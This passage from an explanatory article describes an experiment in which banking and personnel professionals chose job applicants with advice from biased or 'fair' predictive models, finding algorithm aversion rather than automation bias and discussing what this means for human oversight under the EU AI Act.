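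The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and to a lesser extent Germans. The "fair" models ignored both. Then 1,411 personnel and banking professionals from the same two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed. Those who had a generic model were told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

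| Advice | Professionals | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | 474 | Little or no bias | Favoured Germans |
| Generic model | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals followed the generic advice as often as the fair advice, so the warning did not make them more careful with it. They followed neither very closely. Even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model's recommendation.

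Advice that people mostly ignore can still change the overall result if it nearly always points the same way. Suppose that professionals choosing between a man and a woman pick the woman in 52 of 100 pairs when they have no advice. A model then recommends the man in 90 of those pairs and the woman in ten, and each recommendation makes the recommended person five percentage points more likely to be picked. The professionals will now pick the woman 48 times, a slight preference for men.

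Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. They overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic one more often when it agreed with them. The only bias the AI Act requires providers to make overseers aware of is automation bias, so a warning that followed its wording would not have addressed what these professionals did wrong. The experiment offers some support for Green's view that institutions should fix the tool first, since the fair model removed the gender bias, though not the bias in favour of Germans.

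The sums at stake were only a few euros, and adding numbers is a crude stand-in for a job. A real loan officer also sees more of an applicant than six characteristics in a table, which might help her correct a score or give her more ways to discriminate. In interviews, 13 of the professionals said they needed better guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. When their own view of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. Overseers like these would probably go along with a discriminatory model if their bank had chosen it because it was profitable.
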